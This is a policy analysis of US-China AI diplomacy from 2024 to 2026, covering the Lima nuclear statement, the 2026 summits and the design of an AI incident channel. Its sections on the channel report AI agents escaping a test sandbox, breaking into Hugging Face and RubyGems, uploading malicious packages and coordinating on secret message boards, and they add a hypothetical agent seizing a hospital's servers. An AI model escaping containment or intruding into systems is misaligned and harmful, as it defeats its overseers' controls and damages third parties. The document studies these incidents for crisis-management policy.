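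China was slow to agree. At a press briefing in Lima that November, a reporter said that China had recently refused to sign a document from a Seoul conference that ruled out AI in nuclear launches, and asked what had changed. Sullivan wouldn't explain Beijing's reasoning, but he said the two sides now had an agreement that they did not have at Woodside, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024).

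He later wrote that the sentence took over a year to negotiate. He says Chinese officials are suspicious of American proposals for reducing risk, and Russia had opposed similar language in international bodies, so agreeing to it with Washington would put Beijing openly at odds with Moscow. The statement was therefore hard to get even though it placed almost no constraints on China's nuclear forces, and an organiser who looked only at the text would have badly underestimated the difficulty.

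The Geneva meeting may have helped bring about the agreement, but the two sides could probably have reached it without the meeting. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026) says that the dialogue "produced" the agreement, but the evidence for this is thin. Neither Geneva readout mentions nuclear weapons, and if Sullivan is right about how long the negotiation took, it began well before the delegations met. He and his Chinese counterpart also had their own series of high-level meetings.

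### What the Lima statement commits each side to

Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and stressed that military AI should be developed "in a prudent and responsible manner". China's official summary of the meeting echoed the nuclear point, according to a Reuters report in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, so the American account isn't the only evidence for this agreement.

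The wording covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not the steps leading up to it, so it falls short of Doshi's original aim of keeping AI out of nuclear command and control. Suppose an AI system analyzes radar data, concludes that missiles are on their way, picks targets for a counterattack and recommends a launch within six minutes. If a president approves, a human has made the decision and both governments have kept their word, even though the president may have had no way to check any of the system's output. The statement doesn't define human control, so it leaves open how much a person must understand for that control to be real.

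Neither government had to accept inspections, and it's hard to see what inspectors would have looked at. Sullivan points out that missiles and warheads can be counted, while it is much harder to find out everything an algorithm can do or where someone is using it. An inspector in a command bunker might see an officer with a key, but the software advising the officer could change the next day.

The two sides could accept the promise without verification because it required them to give up so little. Sullivan told reporters he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons over to AI, and a government that secretly did so would mostly endanger itself, since the AI could start a war by mistake. Verification would matter more for a promise to keep AI out of early-warning systems. A general might believe that faster warning gave his country an advantage, and he would want proof that the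 other side wasn't using AI for it.

Sullivan defended the statement as a place to start. He thought the long-term risk was that two nuclear powers with advanced AI would be unable to agree on "basically anything" in either field. That is a reasonable case for a first agreement, but it depends on a second one following. According to the Asia Society's analysis, the Lima statement was still the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries as of mid-2026.

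In May 2026, Sun Chenghao, one of the Tsinghua researchers who had written about the Geneva talks, proposed additions, which AI Safety in China summarises. He would bring in other nuclear powers, including Russia, Britain and France, and have China and the United States work out detailed ways of assessing and controlling the risks. He considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic, so the two countries would need to agree on which uses are acceptable. The Lima text doesn't define acceptable uses, and it is even vaguer about the rest of military AI.

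### Why the talks stopped

A second round was still possible after the disappointing talks in Geneva. On 29 August 2024, after 14 hours of meetings in Beijing, Sullivan said the two sides had discussed "work towards another round of AI safety and risk talks" (White House, *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan in Press Conference*, 2024). This is only his account, and he didn't give a date for the next round, but it suggests that neither government had given up on the talks by then.

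The gap after the Geneva talks spanned two US administrations. Biden was president for the first eight months, and his officials wanted to continue the talks. The Trump administration was in charge for roughly the next sixteen, until Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to restart the dialogue. An explanation for one period may not apply to the other.

One possible explanation is that the two governments had no agreed agenda. Their differing announcements before Geneva and differing readouts afterwards support this, as do complaints of mismatched expectations from both countries, by Sun and Zhang and by Singer. Such disagreement could easily have delayed a second meeting. It explains the long silence after January 2025 less well, because there is little sign that the two governments were even trying to agree on an agenda during that period.

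China's own readout is the best evidence that US export controls mattered. Sun and Zhang wrote that American pressure on the technology sector was "significantly dampening" China's willingness to cooperate on AI, and that Washington couldn't expect to keep the two subjects apart. Early in 2024, after talks with Chinese officials in Bangkok, Sullivan had said that more restrictions were coming, according to the South China Morning Post's *China-US talks in Bangkok yield ‘useful’ discussions on Taiwan, other issues*.

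But the chip dispute can't have made agreement impossible. At the Lima meeting, Xi complained about the controls in his opening remarks but still accepted the nuclear statement. In 2026 Beijing agreed to new talks with the dispute still unresolved. The controls probably made China less eager and gave its diplomats another issue to raise. No public Chinese statement in the official accounts of 2024 makes lifting the controls a condition for a second round.

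Doshi says that the choice of the foreign ministry limited the substance of the Geneva talks. The Asia Society analysis argues that weak institutions were the main reason the channel didn't survive the change of president. No agency on either side had both the technical staff and the authority to continue the work, so the dialogue ended when the officials left. Beijing seems to have taken the staffing problem seriously by July 2026, when Quartz (2026) reported that China was consulting internally about which ministries to send and wanted technical talks rather than political ones.

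This explains why the talks were fragile better than it explains why they stopped. The Lima statement came out of the same diplomatic and security channels. In May 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and a Chinese vice finance minister were arranging the restart, according to the Wall Street Journal report, and neither of them runs an agency that tests AI. Political interest was enough to get the two sides talking again, even though the institutional problem was unsolved.

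The Geneva talks took place less than six months before the US election, and Sun and Zhang mentioned uncertainty about its outcome as a problem for the dialogue. Reporters in Lima asked Sullivan whether he had any assurance that Trump's team would carry out the agreement on AI. "No, obviously not," he said. He urged the incoming officials to continue the talks, but he told the Los Angeles Times that they took a more laissez-faire view of AI and didn't seem interested.

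Other evidence supports Sullivan's account, though he has an obvious reason to blame his successors. The Wall Street Journal described the talks being considered in May 2026 as the current administration's first engagement with China on AI. That same month Aalok Mehta, who directs the AI centre at CSIS, told the Los Angeles Times that there was "almost no support" among US policymakers for formal discussions with China on governing AI, because they saw a winner-take-all race. The administration changed course only after Mythos alarmed it.

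The change of president is therefore the best explanation for the longer part of the gap. It can't explain the delay during the eight months before it, which disagreement over chips and the agenda more likely caused. The evidence for that is limited, since Sullivan's remark in Beijing doesn't show how close the two sides were to a date or which of them was holding back.

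## What did Washington and Beijing agree on AI in 2026?

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, and AI came up each time. They agreed to restart official talks and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. According to one American official, they also agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions. But as of early December 2026, there was no public sign that the channel was working or that officials had held a separate session of the talks.

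### May: an agreement the White House left out

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. During the visit, Bessent told CNBC that the two delegations were discussing "guardrails" for AI. He said they would set up a protocol of best practices to keep non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models. Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* that Bessent thought China was interested in guardrails because the United States was ahead in AI.

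The White House's summary of the summit, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), covers aircraft, beef, soybeans and rare earths but doesn't mention AI. The clearest confirmation came from a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun. He told reporters on 19 May that the two leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). He was answering a question, and the published account gives no date, agenda or list of participants for the dialogue.

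It isn't clear why the White House left AI out. Its officials may have found the subject awkward to publicize. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reports that shortly before the trip, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had written a memo accusing Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal advanced AI from American companies. Trump had also gone to Beijing to bring back trade deals, and a promise to talk about AI would have added little to them.

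Outside experts disagreed about how much the promise was worth. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) credited the summit with moving AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for talks. The American editors' introduction to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum of specialists hosted at Stanford University, referred to the "uncertain promise" of the new channels.

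Bessent's protocol seems to have disappeared, since it isn't among the AI items the White House announced in September. In November he talked about exchanging ways to test models before release, but a good test doesn't by itself keep a model away from criminals.

### September: one dialogue with two names

On 20 September, four days before Xi was due at the White House, Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met China's vice premier, He Lifeng, and its trade negotiator, Li Chenggang, at JPMorgan's headquarters in New York. According to Stanciuc, the Americans proposed that the two countries notify each other of any AI incident serious enough to count as a national security event. Bessent presented this as a line of communication rather than a treaty. Greer said the talks excluded export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment, the issue Beijing had most consistently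 wanted to reopen.

The Chinese side didn't publicly accept or reject the American proposal. Li called the talks "not bad". A report by the state news agency Xinhua, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), mentioned AI in its headline but, as Stanciuc noted, didn't address the proposal. The two sides agreed to meet again about AI but didn't settle when, where or in what form.

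All four men worked mainly on trade and finance. This helped because they were already meeting regularly and could take a proposal straight to their presidents. But it also meant that AI was discussed alongside tariffs and rare earths, by the people who would normally bargain over chips. Because no separate group of officials handled AI, keeping chips out of the conversation depended on the negotiators' restraint.

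At their White House meeting on 24 September, Xi urged safeguards on AI while Trump resisted curbs, The Business Times reported in *‘Under human control’* (2026). Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. According to China's readout, as described in Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries could continue their AI dialogue and jointly prevent the technology's misuse.

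The White House published its account late the next day in a fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). It announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on the dangers and benefits of the technology. The two governments were to hold the next exchange by November 2026 and set up a communication channel for "SI incidents". The trigger for using the channel was undefined, and Berkowitz pointed out that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

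China's statement of 26 September called the same thing the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The White House had written that both countries agreed to use the term "super intelligence". Reuters reported that Beijing said only that it valued Washington's use of the term, which doesn't commit Chinese officials to using it. Their readout of the Shenzhen meeting in November still referred to "artificial intelligence", so they evidently didn't feel bound to adopt the new term.

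Trump prefers "super intelligence" because he thinks the word "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. But researchers generally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human, and nobody is known to have built one. A reader of the American text could wrongly conclude that the dialogue is about hypothetical future machines, when Bessent had been talking about agents and cyberattacks that already exist. More importantly, the two governments gave different accounts of something as simple as a name, which is a reason for caution about points on which only one of them has published anything.

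On 26 September, Washington and Beijing confirmed that they would create an AI incident channel, the main item in their talks, and speed up work on crisis communication between their militaries (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). Analysts saw no major breakthrough in the summit, but they thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

Kratsios soon set limits on what the dialogue could become. "International dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance," he wrote in a post quoted by Stan (2026) in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. This position would still let the two governments exchange warnings, but it would make it harder for American officials to turn the dialogue into rules that also bind other countries, or to accept China's long-standing wish to give the United Nations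 the leading role.

### November: a chip rule three days before the summit

On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations, a New York non-profit, that the coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the new dialogue. He expected the two countries to exchange testing methods, as well as best practices for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", The Straits Times reported. He warned his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between them. Almost seven weeks after the White House announced the incident channel, he still described it as something the two sides had agreed to establish.

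Six days later the US Commerce Department tightened its chip controls. Existing rules limited which chips a Chinese company could buy, but the company could still rent time on better ones over the internet, from a data centre in another country. The new rule restricted such rentals. HotNews.ro's *Mesajul lui Xi după întâlnirea cu Trump* describes the measures as interim, so the department could still revise them. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

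This was a good test of whether the two governments could keep AI safety separate from the chip dispute. In Geneva in 2024, the Chinese delegates had brought up chips almost at once. This time they had a new grievance, and Xi was about to see Trump. Yet the meeting on 19 November went ahead, and Xi asked for closer coordination on AI risks. Reuters' *China’s Xi says US should do ‘right thing’ on Taiwan* (2026) quotes him as saying that disagreements the two countries can't resolve immediately should be "constructively managed".

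Still, Beijing had other reasons to stay calm that week. Xi was hosting the leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), and a public quarrel with his most important guest would have spoiled the occasion. He met Trump at the airport, which he had never done for a foreign leader, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). A working meeting of AI officials scheduled for the following week would have been a harder test of Beijing's restraint, because Beijing could have cancelled it in protest, but there is no public record of one being scheduled.

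The trade talks provide slightly better evidence. American and Chinese agriculture negotiators met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, a week after the chip rule, so Beijing didn't respond by suspending contacts with Washington. At the end of the month, however, China announced export controls on certain robots, their key parts and the associated software, and limits on some AI products were expected to follow. *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026), an article on a German investor site, reports the controls but doesn't present them as retaliation. They suggest that technology disputes will keep causing new grievances whatever happens in the AI talks.

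The two governments can keep the AI dialogue separate from their other disputes only up to a point. In a CNBC interview on 20 November, Bessent defended the tighter chip rules, praised the presidents' agreement on military AI, and said American laboratories had to stay ahead of "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Diplomats can leave chips off the agenda, but the dialogue is supposed to cover cyberattacks, among other things. If American officials bring evidence that a Chinese model was used in an attack on an American company, the Chinese delegation will probably treat it as an accusation, even if the Americans call it an incident report.

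### The military agreement that nobody has published

In the same interview, Bessent announced what could be the most important result of the Shenzhen meeting. He said Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". A moment later he put it differently, saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Both versions appear in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

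The two sentences would have very different effects. Suppose a missile is heading for a warship, and an AI system on board has three seconds to shoot it down. Under the first version, a sailor would have to take part in the decision to fire, and there may not be time. The second version wouldn't apply, since shooting down one missile isn't a major operation. Bessent also didn't explain how much a human has to do in an operation that clearly is major. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander could approve the whole operation once or would have to confirm each strike.

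China's account is much vaguer. According to Global Times, which relayed the state news agency's readout, Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The readout doesn't mention military operations or record any agreement by Trump.

Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) does record agreements on subjects other than AI, including one to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability", the two sides' term for a steadier relationship. Chinese officials were therefore willing to publish a joint commitment from Shenzhen. The action plan might eventually cover AI, but the readout includes no commitment that it will.

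Bessent's account of the agreement could be true. Xi had been calling for human control of AI since at least July, so he could easily have nodded when Trump suggested applying it to the armed forces. But the claim comes from one American official, who made it on television the day after the meeting and also called the agreement one of the trip's main achievements. According to VOA, the understanding did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. By comparison, both governments included the 2024 promise about nuclear weapons in their own accounts of the Lima meeting. The Shenzhen understanding would cover many more uses of force, but there is much less evidence that China accepted it.

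China may also have more reason to avoid putting this principle in writing. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's military wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. A general might well want a machine to choose targets in a fast-moving battle. Liao supports the principle. He worries that without clear limits, commanders under pressure will come to rely on whatever the machine recommends.

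TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it. A written version would have to settle these hard questions. For now, the understanding is best treated as an American report of a conversation, which Chinese officials could easily confirm.

### Did the dialogue meet by the end of November?

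There seem to be no news reports, up to early December, of a separate session of the Super Intelligence Dialogue. Officials may have met without telling the press, or a ministry may have posted a notice that newspapers ignored. But an unreported session seems less likely because both governments were eager to publicise progress in their relationship that month and announced even meetings about farm products.

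The other possibility is that the summit itself was the exchange. When the White House published its deadline in September, The Korea Times wrote that the deadline appeared to refer to the presidents' expected meeting in Shenzhen. Bessent's remark that the meeting would advance the dialogue fits this reading. So does the word "next" in the fact sheet, which implies that the White House counted the September talks as an earlier exchange, although AI was only one of several subjects discussed there.

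On that reading the governments met their deadline, but the presidents had very little time for AI. They talked for an hour, according to Ng, and also had to deal with trade and Taiwan. In his opening remarks Trump brought up Iran, the Strait of Hormuz and American farmers. It seems unlikely that they also compared methods for testing advanced models, as Bessent had hoped. In public that day, Xi called for coordination on AI, while Trump told the APEC leaders that he opposed global regulation, as Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported. Trump did add that the technology had "some bad elements" and that "we have to be careful".

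The incident channel was also unfinished. According to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*, a Brazilian report from the day of the summit, the two sides were expected to settle its details in the following days. They do not seem to have announced by early December that they had done so.

The leaders discussed AI in November, but neither government has shown publicly that the dialogue met in any other form. This makes it harder to judge whether the dialogue is lasting, because counting meetings only works if the governments make clear what counts as one. If every conversation between the presidents counts as a meeting, the dialogue will look healthy as long as they remain on good terms, even if AI experts from the two countries never meet.

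### Why the Board of Trade moved faster

The May summit also produced the US-China Board of Trade, a forum where the two governments negotiate over goods that neither considers sensitive. At first it was nearly as vague as the AI dialogue. *Trade Deliverables from U.S.-China Summit*, a summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, noted that the governments had not said when the board would begin work or which goods it would cover.

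By September Washington and Beijing had agreed on better tariff treatment for $30 billion of goods in each direction, and the White House announced that the Board of Trade had begun operating. The board held its first meeting by video on 13 November, according to the Chinese commerce ministry's statement in Ng's report. Ten days later its agriculture group held two days of talks in Beijing about product regulation and market access, as News' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026) reported.

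The table compares the board with the AI items, as of early December 2026.

| Item | Who announced it, and when | Published text | Is it working? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official AI dialogue | China in May, both governments in September | Separate statements, with different names | No reports of a separate session |
| AI incident channel | Both governments in September | Separate statements, with no clear definition of an incident | No public sign of it |
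| Protocol against misuse by non-state groups | Bessent in May | None known | No public sign of it |
| Exchange of testing methods | Bessent in November | His prepared speech | No public sign of it |
| Human involvement in major military operations | Bessent in November | None known | Impossible to tell |
| Board of Trade | The White House in May | White House fact sheets | Yes, with meetings in November |

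The comparison is a little unfair to the AI dialogue. The board took six months from its charter to its first meeting. If the AI dialogue began in September, when the White House said the two countries had "established" it, it was only ten weeks old by early December. The board had also led to meetings but not to lower tariffs, as *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* describes the tariff package as still not final on 2 December.

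But the board had advantages that the AI dialogue lacked. Trade officials in both countries had spent years negotiating over tariffs, so they knew their counterparts and what they were supposed to produce. They could also start with a manageable subject. George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, told Ng that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chips, and that both sides might want to start with something "relatively easy" to build trust. The AI dialogue's stated task was to "exchange views", which made it hard to prepare for a meeting or to know afterwards whether it had succeeded.

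Trade negotiators also faced a deadline with consequences, unlike the deadline for the AI dialogue. The trade truce was due to expire on 10 November, and the governments extended it to 10 January 2027. If they don't extend it again or replace it, suspended tariffs and Chinese controls on rare earths could return, which companies in both countries would notice immediately.

The presidents' next chance to talk is the G20 summit of large economies in Miami on 14 and 15 December. About two weeks before the summit, Trump told Fox News that Xi planned to attend, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami*, citing the South China Morning Post, lists trade, AI regulation and Taiwan as subjects for their meeting. It mentions a possible result on tariffs but none on AI.

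## What would an AI incident channel need in order to work?

When Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to set up an AI incident channel, they left almost everything about how it would work undecided. Setting up the phone line is the easy part. For a warning to get from an AI company in San Francisco to an official in Beijing, the company first has to tell the US government. US officials then have to decide that the incident is serious enough to report, and they need to know which Chinese office to contact. That office has to be sure the message is genuine, understand it and reply in time to be useful. Afterwards, somebody should work out what went wrong. Researchers have proposed ways to do most of this, but as of early December 2026 the two governments had not published details of any of these steps.

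### The break-ins that made the idea urgent

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had weakened their usual refusal to help with hacking, and one of them was more capable than any model it had released. The AI agents were supposed to solve their exercises inside a *sandbox*, a sealed-off computing environment, but they found a way onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face to get data (Common Dreams, *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*). Hugging Face detected and announced the break-in. OpenAI did not say until the following week that its own models were responsible.

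More cases soon emerged. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, an opinion piece, says that Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its agents had hacked other companies, and that Meta disclosed one. OpenAI also confirmed that its agents had hit RubyGems, a store of code used across the software industry. The researchers who discovered this said the agents had uploaded about 2,000 malicious packages and tried to steal login details, but OpenAI called the agents' actions "benign".

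Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times before the Shenzhen summit, said it was unclear how Washington or Beijing would assure the other that such a break-in was not a deliberate attack.

The Hugging Face case suggests that such assurance could take days, because the victim noticed the attack before the developer knew it was responsible. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that Bessent said each side should be able to send prompt warnings about incidents involving its own models. But a government can't warn anyone about an agent's escape if it doesn't know about it, so the channel also needs to carry questions from victims.

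### A hotline, a contact list or a standing dialogue

In *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, an article for the legal website Lawfare, Ruhl (2024) proposed either a new hotline or an explicit agreement to discuss AI incidents on existing ones. Either would cover both military and civilian AI. In one of his scenarios, an American autonomous craft loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, and the US military wants to tell its Chinese counterpart that whatever the craft does next is unintended. In another, China learns that an AI system from a third country is accumulating resources on the stock markets and trying to get into critical infrastructure. The two governments might have only minutes to respond.

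Ruhl also suggests that each government could notify the other of major training runs and new military AI systems. Governments would find this much harder to accept than a call after an accident, because it would tell a rival when to expect a more powerful model. They could adopt the hotline without these notifications.

Elmgren and Koh, researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, doubt that the existing lines are good enough. In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* (2026), they point out that a call on the phone link between the two defence ministries requires 48 hours' notice, and that the existing channels lack AI specialists. They recommend a separate civilian channel that carries only technical information about incidents. Using it would be voluntary, and staff would keep it working by exchanging messages regularly when nothing was wrong.

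The most elaborate plan, also from IAPS, is Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*. It would make the notification procedure part of a standing dialogue. The participants would also agree on definitions of AI risks and incidents, routinely share information about incidents and domestic rules, and review serious cases together afterwards. A coordinating group would oversee subgroups of technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and company representatives, and the governments would introduce the dialogue in phases. Existing defence channels would handle military AI in the physical world, such as Ruhl's stray craft.

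Xiao would start smaller, with emergency contacts in the relevant agencies. In time she would like the two governments to tell each other about unexpected behaviour by advanced models, major AI-enabled cyberattacks, AI failures that affect critical infrastructure, and weaknesses in AI systems.

Xiao's list of contacts could be ready within weeks, but officials could use it only to find out whom to call. Godek and Elmgren's meetings would also settle what counts as an incident. But they would take much longer to organise, and including company representatives could make both governments worry more about leaks. The governments could start with the contacts and add the meetings later.

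### When should one government tell the other?

Governments can't report incidents that companies keep to themselves. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, told VOA that both countries would first need systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other, he said.

The United States and China both have some rules on reporting incidents. California's 2025 law on advanced AI gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours to alert an authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Chinese regulations that took effect in November 2025 require network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours. But California's law doesn't require anyone to notify the Chinese government, and the Chinese regulations concern networks rather than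 AI specifically. Elmgren and Koh consider the reporting systems in both countries underdeveloped.

They would start building the channel anyway, because they think waiting for mature reporting systems could take too long. This seems right, at least for attacks that the victim has noticed. If Beijing asks about a break-in, American officials can call the few companies that might be responsible, whether or not the law required those companies to report it. Reporting laws matter more for incidents that the victim can't detect or trace.

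The threshold for using the channel is also unsettled. Triolo thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent getting into websites or other internet resources without permission. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm. Elmgren and Koh's definition requires a danger to life or property that calls for "an urgent large-scale response", which excludes gradual problems such as a model slowly becoming less accurate.

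The table applies these three standards to three cases. The judgements are illustrative. Triolo gave one likely trigger, not a complete list.

| Standard | An agent enters a foreign website but does little damage | An agent shuts down a foreign hospital | Criminals steal a powerful model and spread it online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triolo: unauthorised access by an agent | Report | Report | Not covered |
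| Chan: serious physical or economic harm | Don't report | Report | Report once it causes serious harm |
| Elmgren and Koh: urgent large-scale response | Don't report | Report if the response is large enough | Report |

Under the two stricter standards, many of the break-ins that made the channel seem urgent might not have led to a call. But if every unauthorised entry counted, the duty officers could be very busy. The Nation cites security researchers who say that more than two dozen sites were hit in raids that OpenAI had not acknowledged. Staff could telephone at once about serious harm and send a regular list of lesser break-ins, which would also give them a reason to use the channel in quiet periods. Elmgren and Koh propose three tiers for deciding when and how to use the channel.

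Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, divided possible incidents by cause, separating accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI. This distinction would be useful in a review, but an official may not be able to make it during an emergency. Even experts who know the facts can disagree about how to describe them. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to calling OpenAI's agents "rogue" because they were carrying out a task the company had given them. A threshold based on what happened to the victim would avoid that argument during the first call.

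### Who answers, and what can they believe?

It is clearer who would lead an incident channel politically than who would staff it. Bessent and He Lifeng have led the discussions, but neither can be on call around the clock. Bessent's Treasury Department, together with the National Security Council, directed and wrote the November chip rule, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. If the Treasury ran the channel, Chinese officials would have to report their accidents to the people limiting China's computing power.

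Asia Society lists nine American bodies that could contribute, including the Treasury, the State Department and the National Security Agency. None of them clearly has authority over testing models, deciding on their release and negotiating with China about the risks. Responsibility in China is also divided among several ministries, regulators and security agencies.

Elmgren and Koh suggest pairing a diplomatic office with a technical one in each country. The State Department could lead on the American side, since it already hosts a centre for reducing nuclear risks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models for the US government, would provide the expertise. It has testing agreements with the major American developers, so it would know whom to call. On the Chinese side, the foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet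 regulator that oversees security checks on AI models. Pairing the offices would help with the gap between expertise and authority that Xiao describes, but both might then have to approve each message.

No agreed message template is public. Elmgren and Koh would base one on existing templates, such as the reporting framework for AI incidents from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). They would limit messages to technical facts, leave out judgements about who was responsible, and handle clearly hostile acts by a state through other channels. Separating out hostile acts is reasonable once the facts are known, but in the first few hours the recipient's main question is whether the act was hostile, so the channel has to accept reports from people who don't yet know.

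An AI incident channel would need a way to authenticate messages, because a forged warning could persuade a hospital or power company to shut down its own systems. Ruhl, Xiao, and Elmgren and Koh don't discuss authentication, and the governments haven't said anything about it. AI can imitate a familiar voice, so recognising the caller's voice isn't enough. Officials could exchange secret codes in person and confirm an urgent message by calling back on a second line. The equipment should be separate from ordinary government networks, since an agent that has broken into those networks might be able to read or alter the messages.

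The governments have not announced a deadline for replies. Forty-eight hours would be too slow if an AI agent were still moving through a network, but no government could promise a full explanation within an hour. The channel should therefore have two deadlines, perhaps fifteen minutes to confirm receipt and a day to give a first account of the cause. These would not guarantee an answer, since Chinese officials have left American calls unanswered in earlier crises, but if a deadline passed, the caller would know to try another route.

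Finally, there is no public plan for reviewing incidents afterwards. Godek and Elmgren include such reviews among their dialogue's four functions, and the Hugging Face case shows why they matter. OpenAI published its preliminary findings in July. In late August, outside researchers it had brought in published a much more detailed report, which showed that the attack had been far bigger than anyone had suspected. It described about 1,200 agents coordinating through secret message boards.

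A joint review would probably work best if it focused on what happened and how to prevent it. ChinaTalk's *how trump and xi can do ai safety* cites as a warning the 2015 pledge by the US and Chinese governments not to hack for trade secrets to help their companies. The pledge was short-lived, and neither side trusted the other to judge "intent". Reviewers can check when an agent entered a network even if they disagree about whether anyone intended it to.

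### A hospital attack, hour by hour

Suppose an American company is testing an unreleased model. At 2 a.m. on a winter Saturday in San Francisco, one of its agents gets out of the sandbox. It breaks into the network of a large hospital in Chengdu, China, where it is 6 p.m., and takes over the servers to run its own programs. Doctors can no longer open patient records or see test results.

For the first hour, the hospital's technicians assume criminals are responsible. By the second hour, they have reported the attack, and ambulances are taking patients elsewhere. Two hours later, investigators trace the traffic to rented servers in Virginia. Anyone with a credit card could have rented them, including a criminal gang, an AI company or an American spy agency.

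The duty officer at the Chinese internet regulator wants to ask Washington about it, but he needs permission from the foreign ministry. It is late on Saturday, and the official who could approve the message might prefer to wait until morning. Asking would also reveal that the hospital is vulnerable and how well Chinese investigators can trace an attack. If the two governments have already agreed on a standard first question, he can send it in the fifth hour without approval. The message contains the time of the attack, the server addresses and a request for American help in stopping the traffic.

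It is now 10 a.m. in Washington. The American duty officer checks that the message is genuine and confirms receipt within fifteen minutes. She would like to add that the US government isn't behind the attack, but she doesn't know whether that's true, because spy agencies don't tell her about their operations. Also, if American officials denied involvement whenever they could, a later failure to deny it would look like a confession. She replies only that her office is looking for the source.

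CAISI contacts the AI companies and the owner of the servers. In the seventh hour, an engineer finds the agent in her company's records and shuts it down. The attack is over, but nobody in Chengdu knows that. The company's lawyers don't want to admit anything until they are certain. Some American officials don't want to reveal that an unreleased model can break into a hospital by itself. If the lawyers and officials argue until Monday, Chinese leaders will have spent two nights wondering whether the attack was deliberate.

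To repair its network safely, the hospital needs to know when the agent got in, which accounts it created and which files it changed. That information reveals something about the agent's abilities, but the Americans can leave out the model's name, its test scores and the instructions the company gave it. In the ninth hour, they could tell Beijing that an agent from an American company entered the network by accident during a test and that the company has stopped it, and explain how to remove what it left behind.

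Chinese officials might still suspect a cover story, because authentication proves only that the message came from Washington, and a real attacker would know the same technical details. The claim becomes more believable if the traffic stopped when the Americans say it did and their repair instructions work. The company's records of the test would be the best evidence, but they would also reveal the most about the model. A few experts from both countries could examine the relevant parts during the review. By then, the channel would already have served its main purpose if Beijing had waited for an explanation before retaliating.

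### What governments promised after Chernobyl

The closest precedent for such an agreement is the 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which followed the explosion of a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, on 26 April that year. The Soviet government said nothing publicly until the evening of 28 April, after radiation had set off alarms at a nuclear plant in Sweden and Swedish diplomats had begun asking questions.

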